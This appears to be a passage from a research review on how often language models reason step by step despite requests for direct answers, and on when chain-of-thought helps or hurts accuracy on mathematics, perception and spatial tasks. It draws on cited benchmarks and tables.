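| GSM8K | 0.0% | 93.2% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 100% | 0% |
| MATH | 2.0% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 60.9% | 99.8% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 almost always answered directly when told to. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it mostly gave only the answer to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions even when the prompt said "Think step by step".

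Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B followed the instruction to answer directly on yes-or-no questions but almost never on mathematics. Their Explicit Inference Rates on the open-ended questions were 98% and 99%, so their low compliance on mathematics reflects reasoning rather than faulty formatting. Qwen3-32B usually followed the instruction on GSM8K but not on the harder problems in MATH.

Gemini probably did not explain every yes-or-no answer, so its zeros need a different explanation. A reply fails this test if the provider's software signals hidden reasoning, even if the visible reply is only the answer. The "minimal" setting does not turn reasoning off completely, so such signals probably account for many of the zeros. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of how often Gemini writes out steps in its visible replies.

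### GPT, Claude and Gemini

The evidence for a wider comparison of commercial models is less direct. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports the average reply length of 25 models on a benchmark of 967 factual questions that each take four steps. In one example, the model has to work out who wrote *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), which country he was a citizen of (Ireland), how many three-member committees a group of seven can form (35), and which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael).

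The benchmark has two direct prompts. One offers four options and asks for only the letter, and the other asks for a concise final answer without explanation. The table gives the average number of tokens per reply under direct prompting.

| Family | Average reply length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash 8; 2.5 Flash-Lite 8; 3 Flash Preview 9; 3.1 Flash-Lite 10 |
| GPT | GPT-5.1 12; GPT-5.4 13; GPT-5.2 15; GPT-4o 16 |
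| Claude | Sonnet 4 76; Sonnet 4.5 82; Opus 4 112; Opus 4.1 196; Opus 4.5 332; Sonnet 4.6 611 |
| Llama | Llama 3 70B 11; Llama 3 8B 22; Llama 3.3 70B 38 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5 72B 12; Qwen3-Max 14; Qwen2.5 7B 15; Qwen3 8B 24; Qwen3 32B 33 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 11; R1-Distill-Qwen 32B 68; R1-Distill-Llama 70B 111 |

On average, the Claude model that wrote the least still wrote nearly five times as much as the GPT model that wrote the most. In both the Opus and Sonnet lines, each newer version wrote more than the one before.

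These averages do not show how often a model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average of 611 tokens in the table could mean that every reply was of medium length. It could also mean that the model reasoned at length on about a third of the questions and gave a bare answer on the rest, since it averaged 1,812 tokens when told to think step by step. Gu and colleagues do not report which happened, or whether the averages cover the multiple-choice prompt, the open one or both.

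They also do not report whether the extra text came before or after the answer. The accuracy figures are weak evidence that it came before. On the multiple-choice version, the Claude models with longer replies generally scored higher, with Opus 4.5 reaching 62% and Sonnet 4 reaching 51%. Reasoning before answering could explain this, but the models with longer replies are mostly newer, and newer models may be more accurate anyway.

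A short reply is not reliable evidence that a model answered directly either, because the study does not state the models' reasoning settings and its token counts may omit hidden reasoning. R1-Distill-Llama 70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. Under the direct prompt, it answered 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 40% for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. It did slightly worse when told to think step by step. Its direct-prompt replies averaged 111 tokens, which seems too few to explain such a lead, so the model probably produced a reasoning trace that the count left out.

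The same could be true of Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It averaged nine tokens in this study, yet never passed the answer-only test that Lei and colleagues applied. Hidden reasoning followed by a short visible reply would fit both results. The table is therefore good evidence that Claude models wrote more when asked for only the answer, but it doesn't reliably show that the other families reasoned less.

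### Models from 2023 and 2024

An older comparison shows how quickly the behaviour of leading models changed. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) gave logic puzzles to leading models in December 2023 and to newer ones in August 2024. Each puzzle listed made-up premises, such as "Each sheep is a feline" and "Alex is a sheep", then asked a question like "True or false: Alex is luminous." In the basic condition, the prompt contained only the puzzle. Each model answered about 300 puzzles, which took one to three steps of deduction.

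| Model | Date of test | Average reply length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 1.8 |
| Gemini Pro | December 2023 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | December 2023 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | August 2024 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 300.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2024 | 316.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | August 2024 | 358.7 |

The earlier models usually wrote just "True" or "False". The later ones mostly worked through the premises first, although the prompt had not changed.

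McGinness and Baumgartner infer that the companies had either trained the newer models to reason step by step by default or told them to in hidden system prompts. Their data favour training for at least two of the models. They report that Llama 3.1 405B received no hidden prompt, yet it wrote far more than the 2023 models. For Claude 3 Opus, they reproduce the system prompt that Anthropic had published, which is a few hundred words long and contains no instruction to reason step by step. The messages they sent to Opus averaged 131 tokens, about the same as those they sent to Llama, so Opus received no hidden prompt either, unless the token count left it out.

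Some models released in 2023 already reasoned unprompted. The panel tested by Ariel and colleagues includes two models from that year, Llama 2 and the first Mistral 7B. When the prompt didn't say whether to show working, an average of 100% of the panel's answers on GSM8K were long, so the older models must almost always have given long answers too. The change between 2023 and 2024 may have been largest on questions where a short answer is natural, such as those ending in "True or false", rather than on word problems like GSM8K's.

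Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published system prompt, however, told it to think through mathematics and logic problems step by step before answering. The researchers used the model through a subscription to Anthropic's chat service, so that instruction may well have been in place. If so, its reasoning was prompted under the strict definition, even though the user had not asked for it.

The company that runs a chat product writes the system prompt and chooses the reasoning setting. Either choice can make a model that answers directly in an experiment write out its reasoning at length in the product, or the reverse. Rates measured through a developer interface or on a researcher's own computer therefore cannot show how the same model behaves in a consumer product.

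## How multimodal models behave, and whether reasoning helps them

Some multimodal models also write out their reasoning when asked for only the answer, but there is much less evidence on how often they do it. Written steps usually raise accuracy on text mathematics, but when a question includes an image, they may help with the calculation while making the model worse at reading the picture.

### Models that reasoned despite a direct prompt

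The clearest evidence comes from *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2025), which tested 14 models on questions about images. Of the 1,130 questions, 837 require several steps of inference, and the other 293 mainly test whether the model can recognise what the image shows. One of its two prompts said "Please directly provide the final answer without any other output," and the other asked for a step-by-step answer with all the intermediate reasoning.

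Five models wrote long rationales even when given the direct prompt: Mulberry, LLaVA-CoT, Virgo-72B, QVQ-72B and Kimi k1.5. The researchers marked the comparisons for these models as unreliable "due to the refusal to answer directly". The table shows accuracy for all five and for three of the unmarked models.

| Model | Marked unreliable? | Reasoning questions: direct / step-by-step | Perception questions: direct / step-by-step |
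|---|---|---|---|
| Mulberry | Yes | 16.0% / 18.6% | 37.9% / 42.3% |
| LLaVA-CoT | Yes | 25.0% / 24.4% | 50.2% / 51.5% |
| Virgo-72B | Yes | 44.7% / 41.8% | 75.8% / 74.1% |
| QVQ-72B | Yes | 41.3% / 41.0% | 72.7% / 69.6% |
| Kimi k1.5 | Yes | 40.0% / 40.0% | 62.9% / 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 35.5% / 40.6% | 72.0% / 71.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | No | 36.2% / 38.6% | 75.4% / 68.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | No | 29.4% / 30.3% | 64.2% / 57.3% |

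Kimi k1.5 had the same accuracy on reasoning questions under both prompts, as expected if it reasoned either way, but it answered only 150 questions in total. GPT-4o gained five points from the step-by-step prompt. Mulberry's scores are harder to interpret because the direct prompt often made it produce nonsense. It still had the best average on the benchmark's measure of whether step-by-step prompting helps, which shows that this measure can be misleading when a model ignores the direct prompt.

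All five marked models had training aimed at reasoning. Qwen2-VL-72B was not marked, but QVQ-72B, a version that its developers trained further to reason, was, so the model family alone does not explain the behaviour. Reasoning training does not always produce it either, since two InternVL2.5 models with such training were not marked.

The marks don't show how often any model reasoned. A model that wrote steps on a third of the questions could have received the same mark as one that always did, and an unmarked model may have reasoned occasionally.

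### The missing rates

No one appears to have published rates of unprompted reasoning by model family for questions with images or video. Ariel and colleagues used four benchmarks and Lei and colleagues used six, all of them text-only. Some of the models Ariel and colleagues tested, such as Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 3.1, also accept images, but their rates on text may not carry over to questions with images, since models' rates already differ between text tasks.

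Unprompted reasoning would also be harder to count when questions involve images. If a model replies, "There are two mugs on the left and three on the right, so the answer is 5", the addition is clearly an inferential step. But if it replies, "The image shows five mugs on a table. The answer is 5", the first sentence could be a step towards the answer or just a description. Jiang and colleagues separate image descriptions from logical inferences when they assess the quality of reasoning, and a count of unprompted reasoning would need a similar rule.

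Reply length could also mislead, because a broken reply can count as a very long answer. GThinker-7B, a model trained to reason about images, often broke down without its usual reasoning prompt. In one case, it wrote a marker for a tool call and then blank lines until it reached the token limit.

On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can prevent a model from writing any reasoning before it answers. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) describes a direct condition in which the software compares the probabilities of the option letters right after the question, before the model writes anything. In another condition, the prompt ends with "Let me think step by step", but the software still reads the answer at the next token. A drop in accuracy in this second condition cannot come from bad written reasoning, because the model has not written any.

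### Which visual tasks benefit from written steps

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of visual tasks. It covers 22 models on six kinds of perception task and six kinds of reasoning task. The researchers prompted 14 ordinary models either to answer directly or to think first. The other eight were trained to reason. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the ordinary models thought first.

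| Perception task | Change | Reasoning task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General perception | +0.5 | Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Reading text in images | +0.8 | Science | +2.9 |
| Visual grounding | −4.6 | Logic | +1.9 |
| Hallucination tests | +1.1 | Algorithms | +0.2 |
| Knowledge questions | −3.3 | Spatial reasoning | +0.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 | Several images | +4.9 |

Visual grounding means finding the part of an image that a phrase describes. Knowledge questions require facts that are not in the image. The 12 changes average to a gain of only about half a point, but they include a six-point gain in mathematics and a nearly five-point loss in counting.

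Jin and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with mathematics and science because, once the model has read the image, most of the work is similar to solving a text problem. On questions about several images, the models tended to describe each image first and then reason from the descriptions. On logic and algorithm questions, reasoning tended to help larger models but often hurt smaller ones.

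These figures may understate both the gains and the losses, because the researchers requested direct answers rather than forcing them.

*MME-CoT* reports a similar pattern. Of its nine unmarked models, seven lost accuracy on perception questions with the step-by-step prompt, while five gained on reasoning questions. But how the researchers sorted the questions may have created some of this contrast. They first checked whether chain-of-thought helped GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B on each category, and used the results to help decide which categories needed reasoning. Human experts then reviewed the individual questions.

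Counting in video shows a similar split. *VidNum* (2026), a benchmark of numerical questions about videos, found that zero-shot chain-of-thought changed which questions models answered correctly but did not improve results consistently. The *Zero-shot CoT* section of the project's website, however, reports a gain in overall accuracy, mainly from questions about events and questions that combine several quantities, with frequent losses on simpler perceptual counting. With written steps, every model also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them.

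### Spatial questions and charts

Jin and colleagues found a small average gain for spatial reasoning, but *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly negative results. The paper covers 21 models and 13 multiple-choice benchmarks about positions, distances, depth and movement.

The eight open models, from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families, all scored 0.6 to 4.5 points lower when the prompt told them to write out their thinking first. The paper's text gives an average loss of 3%, but the eight figures average about 2.3 points. The scores of five GPT models changed little, from a gain of 0.5 points for GPT-4o to a loss of 1.2 for GPT-5-nano.

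The remaining eight were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that research groups had trained further to reason about images. Six of them did better without their reasoning prompts. With those prompts, seven of the eight scored below the 62.7% that the original model achieved without a reasoning prompt.

The comparison prompt told the model that it was a spatial-reasoning assistant that solves the user's question, but did not ask for only the answer or forbid it from reasoning first. Some models may therefore have reasoned in both conditions, including Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which was trained specifically to reason before it answers. The losses measure the effect of the instruction to reason that Kancheti and colleagues added, which may differ from the effect of reasoning itself.

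The results also vary between spatial benchmarks. With the reasoning prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 83.8% to 76.1% on the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench, but it rose from 55.4% to 57.1% on 3DSRBench, which also tests three-dimensional understanding.

*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports losses for two models on all three benchmarks. ChartQA asks about values in charts, CLEVR combines tasks such as counting and comparing positions, and CV-Bench tests detailed visual understanding.

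| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: direct / chain-of-thought | InternVL3.5-4B: direct / chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 83.4% / 79.2% | 86.3% / 82.3% |
| CLEVR | 86.3% / 85.7% | 65.5% / 65.2% |
| CV-Bench | 70.8% / 67.0% | 61.8% / 59.8% |

Both models lost about four points on ChartQA, but the differences on CLEVR are too small to mean much. Small losses in any of these studies may not be due to reasoning, because the wording of a prompt can also change accuracy. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tried 61 prompts on ten multimodal models and found that even minor changes could shift accuracy by up to 15%. The fact that the losses are consistent across models and studies is more convincing than the size of any one loss.

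### Why written steps can make a visual answer worse

Once a model has written a description of an image, it can rely on that description even if it is wrong. *Lost in Perception* (2026), which tested five models on physics and geometry problems, found that mistakes in reading a diagram carried into the later reasoning. When the researchers supplied checked descriptions of the diagrams, the models solved a substantial share of the problems they had failed. More careful reasoning from the original misreading could not have reliably fixed those answers.

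Written steps can also add details that are not in the image. Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now the correct choice. When they added a reasoning prompt, the share of questions on which the model chose this option fell from 76% to 43% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 86% to 33% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, and from 68% to 51% for InternVL3-8B.

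In one of these tests, ViGoRL, one of the models trained to reason about images, was given a blank picture and asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. It wrote that the cave entrance was at the bottom of the picture, gave coordinates for it, and answered "below". This test shows that reasoning prompts can encourage models to invent details, but it cannot show how often they do so when they have a real image.

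Models may also use the image less as they write more. Jin and colleagues found that models trained to reason went back to the image less and less during a long chain-of-thought, while they kept re-examining their own words until about the middle. The models also gave more attention to the text they had written and less to the image. Attention is the weight the network gives each earlier token when it computes the next one.

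Sinha and colleagues tested whether the steps contributed to the answer. They interrupted written solutions at different points, added "Therefore the answer is", and measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Smaller models often gave it a high probability almost from the start. On ChartQA, blanking the image barely changed the probability for Qwen2.5-VL-3B once it had the written steps.

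Early confidence in the correct answer could explain why further steps add nothing, but not why they reduce accuracy. Weak use of the image isn't a complete explanation either. On ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B depended on the image far more than the 3B model did, yet it still lost four points with chain-of-thought.

### Longer reasoning in newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (September 2025) tested leading reasoning models on new visual questions and concluded that extra reasoning in text had not yet brought notable gains. However, some commercial models had already improved on particular tasks. Jin and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 18 points higher than the ordinary version on mathematics and 8.5 points higher on counting, but 8.3 points lower on spatial reasoning.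 Reasoning models therefore do not always count worse, although the two versions may differ in more than the length of their reasoning.

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that are easy for people (*Humanity's First Exam*). In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The researchers chose questions that earlier models sometimes got wrong, so the results do not represent everyday use.

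The questions come in groups of four close variants. The main score estimates how often a model would answer all four correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Small differences in ordinary accuracy therefore become large differences in this score.

Kelly and colleagues ran each of the 18 models at a low reasoning setting and at its highest tested setting. The higher setting raised scores by an average of 23 points on mathematics and rule-based tasks such as sorting, but by less than 4 points on vision. The average gain on object counting was 1.9 points. Scores on logical deduction rose by 29.7 points, although only two groups of questions tested it.

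At the higher setting, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-based tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Eight of the 18 models scored lower on vision at that setting, though most of these declines were small enough to be chance. Other models improved substantially, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rose from 35.9% to 55.7%.

A small amount of reasoning can still help. On vision, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% at a minimal setting that produced no reasoning tokens and 30.5% at the low setting. It did no better at the high setting, where it scored 29.2%.

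These results do not contradict the losses in the older studies, because most of these results come from comparing a little reasoning with a lot. The models may also have reasoned step by step in their visible replies, since Kelly and colleagues used no system prompt and the settings control only the separate reasoning trace.

The models' mistakes help explain the pattern. Kelly and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount. People were most accurate on the visual questions, where the models were least accurate.

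### How one score can hide two effects

Suppose two models each score 50% on visual mathematics and 50% on counting when they answer directly. An evaluator asks both for only the answer, but the second model writes out steps every time. If those steps have the average effects that Jin and colleagues measured, the second model scores 56.1% on mathematics and 45.2% on counting.

With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the second model scores 50.7% overall, almost the same as the first. It leads by 3.9 points if four-fifths of the questions are mathematics and trails by 2.6 if four-fifths are counting. Which model looks better therefore depends on the evaluator's choice of questions, even though the models differ only in whether they write out their reasoning.

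A comparison in *MME-CoT* fits this pattern. Under the direct prompt, QVQ-72B wrote out its reasoning, while the paper does not mark Qwen2-VL-72B, the model QVQ was built from, as doing so. QVQ scored 5.1 points higher on reasoning questions and 2.7 points lower on perception questions. When the prompt asked both models for steps, QVQ's lead on reasoning shrank to 2.4 points, and it scored 0.7 points higher on perception. The difference in unprompted reasoning probably explains part of the change, but QVQ also had extra training, and 2.7 points on perception is only about eight questions.

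Under the direct prompt, QVQ scores about three points higher than Qwen2-VL on the benchmark's own mix of questions, and about one point higher if both question types count equally. If perception questions get three-quarters of the weight, Qwen2-VL scores slightly higher.

A model could avoid the loss by reasoning selectively. If it wrote out steps for visual mathematics but gave only a number when asked to count objects, it would gain on the first task without losing on the second. An evaluator would need to measure both accuracy and the rate of unprompted reasoning for each type of task to detect this.

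## What changes the rate within one model

Experiments that use the same model and change only the prompt or the question can isolate one cause at a time, which comparisons between models cannot do. In one experiment, a model showed its working on nearly every grade-school problem, but when researchers added one sentence, it gave only the answer to 93% of them.

### Rewording the request

Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer alone. They ran all 29 panel models on both mathematics benchmarks with each version and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The effect differed between versions. On GSM8K, requested answers were more accurate than forced ones by an average of 6.8 points under one version and 17.8 points under another.

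The difference came from how much the models wrote. Between versions, w moved by at least 20 percentage points in 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500, and in all of them the accuracy of requested answers rose with w. A slightly different count in the same study, used to check predictions made from a short trial run, includes one exception among 17 models on MATH-500. When the researchers forced the answers under the same four versions, accuracy hardly changed. This means the better versions helped by leading the models to work through more of the problems first, not by making the questions clearer or improving direct answers.

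Two further requests tested the extremes. One left out the instruction about working, and w on GSM8K rose to the 100% already mentioned. The other was "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances." It lowered w to 33%, only about ten points below its level under the usual request. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six requests.

### Showing bare answers

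Examples reduced reasoning far more than emphatic wording did. Ariel and colleagues put five example questions before the real one, each followed only by its boxed answer. On GSM8K this cut w from 43.7% to 4.0%, and it lowered w in 28 of the 29 models.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues did the reverse, using worked examples to get models that otherwise answered directly to reason step by step. In both cases the model continues the pattern in the examples. Bare examples also teach the answer format. On BIG-Bench Hard, they raised the share of replies in the required format from 56% to 99%, so a change in accuracy after adding examples may not come from the change in reasoning.

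Random token sampling did not change the combined w of five models, but individual replies can still vary. When the researchers sent the same 20 prompts to Qwen4-Max twice at temperature 0, three prompts got a long reply one time and a short one the other.

### Six ways to prompt the same model

Lei and colleagues compared six prompt modes. One turns the reasoning mode on. The other five turn it off, or nearly off. Of these, one adds nothing else, one adds a request for steps, two add different instructions not to explain, and one adds the opening of the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B in the first five modes. Each cell gives the share of replies that contained only the answer, followed by accuracy.

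| Reasoning mode | Added instruction | BoolQ (yes or no) | MMLU (four options) | GSM8K (free text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | None | 0% / 89.2% | 0% / 85.3% | 0% / 93.1% |
| Off | "Think step by step." | 38.3% / 89.1% | 1.2% / 84.1% | 0% / 94.2% |
| Off | None | 100% / 89.4% | 79.2% / 82.7% | 0% / 93.4% |
| Off | "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." | 0% / 89.5% | 0% / 80.4% | 0% / 51.8% |
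| Off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." | 100% / 89.7% | 99.5% / 80.6% | 93.2% / 44.4% |

On BoolQ, accuracy was almost the same in all five modes, although the model wrote far more in some than in others. On GSM8K, "Think step by step" added less than a point, because the model was already writing out its steps.

Turning the reasoning mode on did not always help either. On MATH, Qwen3-32B scored 59.1% with the mode on and 72.3% with it off, probably because a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply cut off many reasoning traces before they reached an answer. When Ariel and colleagues allowed 30,720 tokens on the MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, the same model scored 97.0% with the mode on and 88.9% with requested chain-of-thought.

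Lei and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on two open-ended benchmarks, and in five of the six cases accuracy was lower with the seemingly milder "soft" instruction, which allows a short lead-in, than with the strict one. On MATH, Qwen3-32B scored 36.9% with the soft instruction and 66.1% with the strict one. Any lead-in disqualifies a reply from counting as answer-only, so the zeros in the table do not show that the model reasoned. The text it wrote before its MATH answers was much less relevant to the question than with no instruction (0.31 on the embedding score, down from 0.85). A plausible reason is that "do not explain" discourages the model from working through the problem, while the permitted lead-in gives it something else to write.

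### What obeying the strict instruction costs

Over all six models, the strict instruction lowered the Explicit Inference Rate in every type of question. These rates pool all the replies:

| Type of question | Reasoning off, no instruction | Reasoning off, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

On open-ended questions, the strict instruction also lowered accuracy by an average of about 15 percentage points in the five models whose reasoning the experimenters could turn off completely, but the results were sharply split. Each cell in the next table gives the share of replies that contained only the answer under the strict instruction, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points.

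| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% / +0.1 | 2.0% / +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% / +0.9 | 1.2% / −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% / −49.0 | 26.8% / −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% / −25.1 | 60.9% / −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% / −22.7 | 99.8% / −28.5 |

Models that followed the instruction to answer without reasoning lost far more points than models that kept reasoning, which lost almost none. The same pattern appears within Qwen3-32B, which lost 49 points on GSM8K, where it followed the instruction on most problems, and six on MATH, where it kept writing out its reasoning on most problems. Qwen3-4B never answered without reasoning on GSM8K, so the scores alone could misleadingly suggest that it is better than Qwen3-32B at answering directly.

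The size of the loss also depends on how well a model can answer directly. GPT-5.4 gave only the answer to every GSM8K question and lost less than half as much as Qwen3-32B.

The average excludes Gemini-3-Flash because its lowest setting does not turn reasoning off completely. Its accuracy rose by 11 points on GSM8K and 12.6 on MATH under the strict instruction, and formatting may be part of the reason. Across the first five modes, about 13% of its replies had no answer box, compared with less than 1% for the other three models that the researchers ran through a provider's interface.

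### Starting the answer for the model

In the sixth mode, Lei and colleagues began the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, and graded only the first boxed answer. On the three Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they compared this mode with the plain setting, which has reasoning off and no added instruction in the prompt. Average accuracy fell by 51 points on open-ended questions (from 83.8% to 32.8%), about 18 points on multiple-choice questions, and 9 points on yes-or-no questions.

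The two smaller losses are misleading. DeepSeek left the first box empty, unclosed or without a readable answer in a third of its replies, and these counted as wrong. The prefilled runs for the two smaller Qwen models also contained a larger share of StrategyQA questions, which are harder than BoolQ's. The last column below excludes DeepSeek and gives the two benchmarks of each type the same weights in both settings.

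| Type of question | Average loss, all four models | Average loss, Qwen models only, same mix of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 9.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Multiple choice | 17.8 points | 9.0 points |
| Open-ended | 51.0 points | 51.7 points |

Starting the answer for the Qwen models had essentially no effect on their accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but lowered it by about 50 percentage points on open-ended mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran Qwen3-235B on their own machines for the prefilled test and through a provider's interface for the other test.

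A prefill can stop a model from reasoning when an instruction does not. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-235B reasoned in 98.9% of its open-ended replies. When the reply was prefilled with an open answer box, 94.5% of its replies contained only the answer. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, filled in the box and then reasoned anyway in 98.9% of its replies. This reasoning came too late to help the first answer, which was right only 18.6% of the time.

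The answer prefix has this effect only when it is in the model's own turn. Lei and colleagues also tried putting it at the end of the user's message. Qwen3-32B then solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and never gave a bare answer, much as it would have without the prefix.

### Where the two studies overlap

Ariel and colleagues usually asked for the final answer "without any working", which is close to the strict instruction that Lei and colleagues used. Both groups also asked for the answer in a box. The studies tested neighbouring versions of one DeepSeek model, and their results nearly match. V4-Flash wrote something other than a bare answer on 13.2% of GSM8K problems and 39.1% of MATH problems. V4.1-Flash wrote more than 16 tokens on 9.7% of GSM8K problems and 38.5% of the MATH-500 problems. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the studies used different measures, model versions and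 selections of MATH problems.

Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-32B answered GSM8K questions almost entirely without step-by-step working and scored 44.4%. When Ariel and colleagues forced it to answer with no room to reason, it scored a similar 40.3%.

The overall rates look much further apart. Explicit inference appeared in 62% of the open-ended replies that Lei and colleagues collected under the strict instruction, whereas roughly 27% to 29% of the requested mathematics answers in the larger panel contained reasoning. Weighting explains part of the gap. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B answered the full benchmarks, so they supply about three-fifths of the replies behind the 62%. Their rates were 97.8% and 56.7%, and Qwen3-235B's was 98.9%, so the remaining three models must average about 18%. Giving all six equal weight lowers the 62% to about 51%. The choice of models probably accounts for much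 of the remaining gap, since two of the six almost never stop reasoning on mathematics.

### Changing the form of the question

Yes-or-no benchmarks and mathematics benchmarks differ in much more than answer format. To isolate the effect of format, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and rewrote them in two other forms. In the yes-or-no form, the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct. In the free-text form, it has to produce the number without seeing any options. Qwen3-32B answered all three forms with its reasoning mode off and no instruction about whether to show its working.

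| Form of the question | Explicit Inference Rate | Only the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 36.9% | 62.5% | 78.9% |
| Multiple choice | 87.0% | 10.5% | 77.8% |
| Free text | 90.1% | 0% | 52.6% |

Replacing the multiple-choice options with a yes-or-no question about a single proposed answer cut explicit inference by 50 points, while removing the options altogether raised it by only three. Accuracy is harder to compare across these formats because guessing would score 50% on yes-or-no questions and almost nothing in free text.

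The rectangle problem described earlier shows the effect under the strict instruction. When the prompt proposed 50 as the area, Qwen3-32B replied only "yes". When the prompt listed four options, the model gave only the letter. When the prompt included no possible answers, the model set up the equation and solved it.

Qwen3-4B was much less sensitive to the rewriting. With reasoning off, it gave just an answer, with no reasoning, for 12.1% of the yes-or-no questions, 3.7% of the multiple-choice questions and none of the free-text ones. Under the strict instruction, these shares were 99.4%, 63.4% and 13.4%. For this model, the form of the question made a large difference only when the prompt also discouraged reasoning.

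More superficial changes had smaller effects. Shuffling the options on MMLU changed the share of bare answers by less than a point in both models. Replacing the option letters with numbers lowered that share by 8 points in Qwen3-4B and raised it by 4.6 in Qwen3-32B.

### Harder questions

Ariel and colleagues tested whether models reason more on hard questions. For each model, they measured a question's difficulty as the percentage of the other models' forced answers to it that were wrong, so that the measure did not depend on the reply they were trying to explain. They then estimated how the odds of a long requested answer changed with difficulty, using a separate baseline for each model so that naturally wordy models would not distort the result.

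Each ten-point increase in difficulty multiplied those odds by 1.11 on both GSM8K and MATH-500. The effect was positive in 23 of 28 models on GSM8K and 22 of 29 on MATH-500. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the analysis also used a separate baseline for each task, the multiplier was 1.07.

These effects are modest. If a model writes at length on 30% of questions where a fifth of forced answers are wrong, its odds of doing so are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. On questions where four-fifths of forced answers are wrong, the odds are 1.11⁶ times as high, or 0.80, which means it writes at length on 44% of them. The difference between models on a single benchmark can be much larger, at nearly 100 percentage points.

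### Do models reason where they need to?

Models may write out steps when they need them, which would explain most of these results. This can be tested by defining need as the accuracy a model loses by answering directly. The evidence from prefilled answers fits this well: the Qwen models lost almost no accuracy on yes-or-no questions, where they seldom reason with the mode off, and about 52 points on open-ended ones, where they nearly always do. The effect of difficulty is also consistent with this explanation.

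It is harder to explain why two models respond to identical questions in opposite ways. The clearest cases are the MMLU questions on moral scenarios and professional law, where Qwen3-4B usually wrote more than the answer and Qwen3-32B almost never did. Accuracy in three of the prompt modes shows that need does not explain this difference, because the smaller model was not the one that benefited from steps on both subjects.

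| Subject and model | Reasoning off, no instruction | Reasoning off, strict instruction | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios, Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 36.5% | 61.2% |
| Moral scenarios, Qwen3-32B | 58.8% | 58.2% | 73.0% |
| Professional law, Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 46.2% | 44.5% |
| Professional law, Qwen3-32B | 58.6% | 59.5% | 64.7% |

Only one of the four rows fits the explanation well. The extra text Qwen3-4B wrote raised its score by 19 points on moral scenarios but by less than a point on law. Qwen3-32B answered both subjects directly, although its reasoning mode would have added 14 points on moral scenarios and 6 on law. A full reasoning trace may help more than a few visible steps, so these gains may overstate what the model lost by answering directly. Even so, it seems to have skipped reasoning that would have helped.

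The strict instruction creates a similar problem for the explanation. Qwen3-32B omitted its steps on GSM8K when told to, and its score fell by 49 points. How readily a model omits the steps is evidently a trait of the model, separate from how much the steps help.

Models trained to reason at length provide further evidence, though it concerns their reasoning traces more than their ordinary replies. *SCoRE* (2025), a benchmark of long-chain commonsense questions, compares DeepSeek's reasoning model with its general chat model. Replies became longer as questions became harder, and the link was stronger in the reasoning model. This comparison measures how much a model writes once it has begun to reason, which may depend on different factors from whether it reasons at all.

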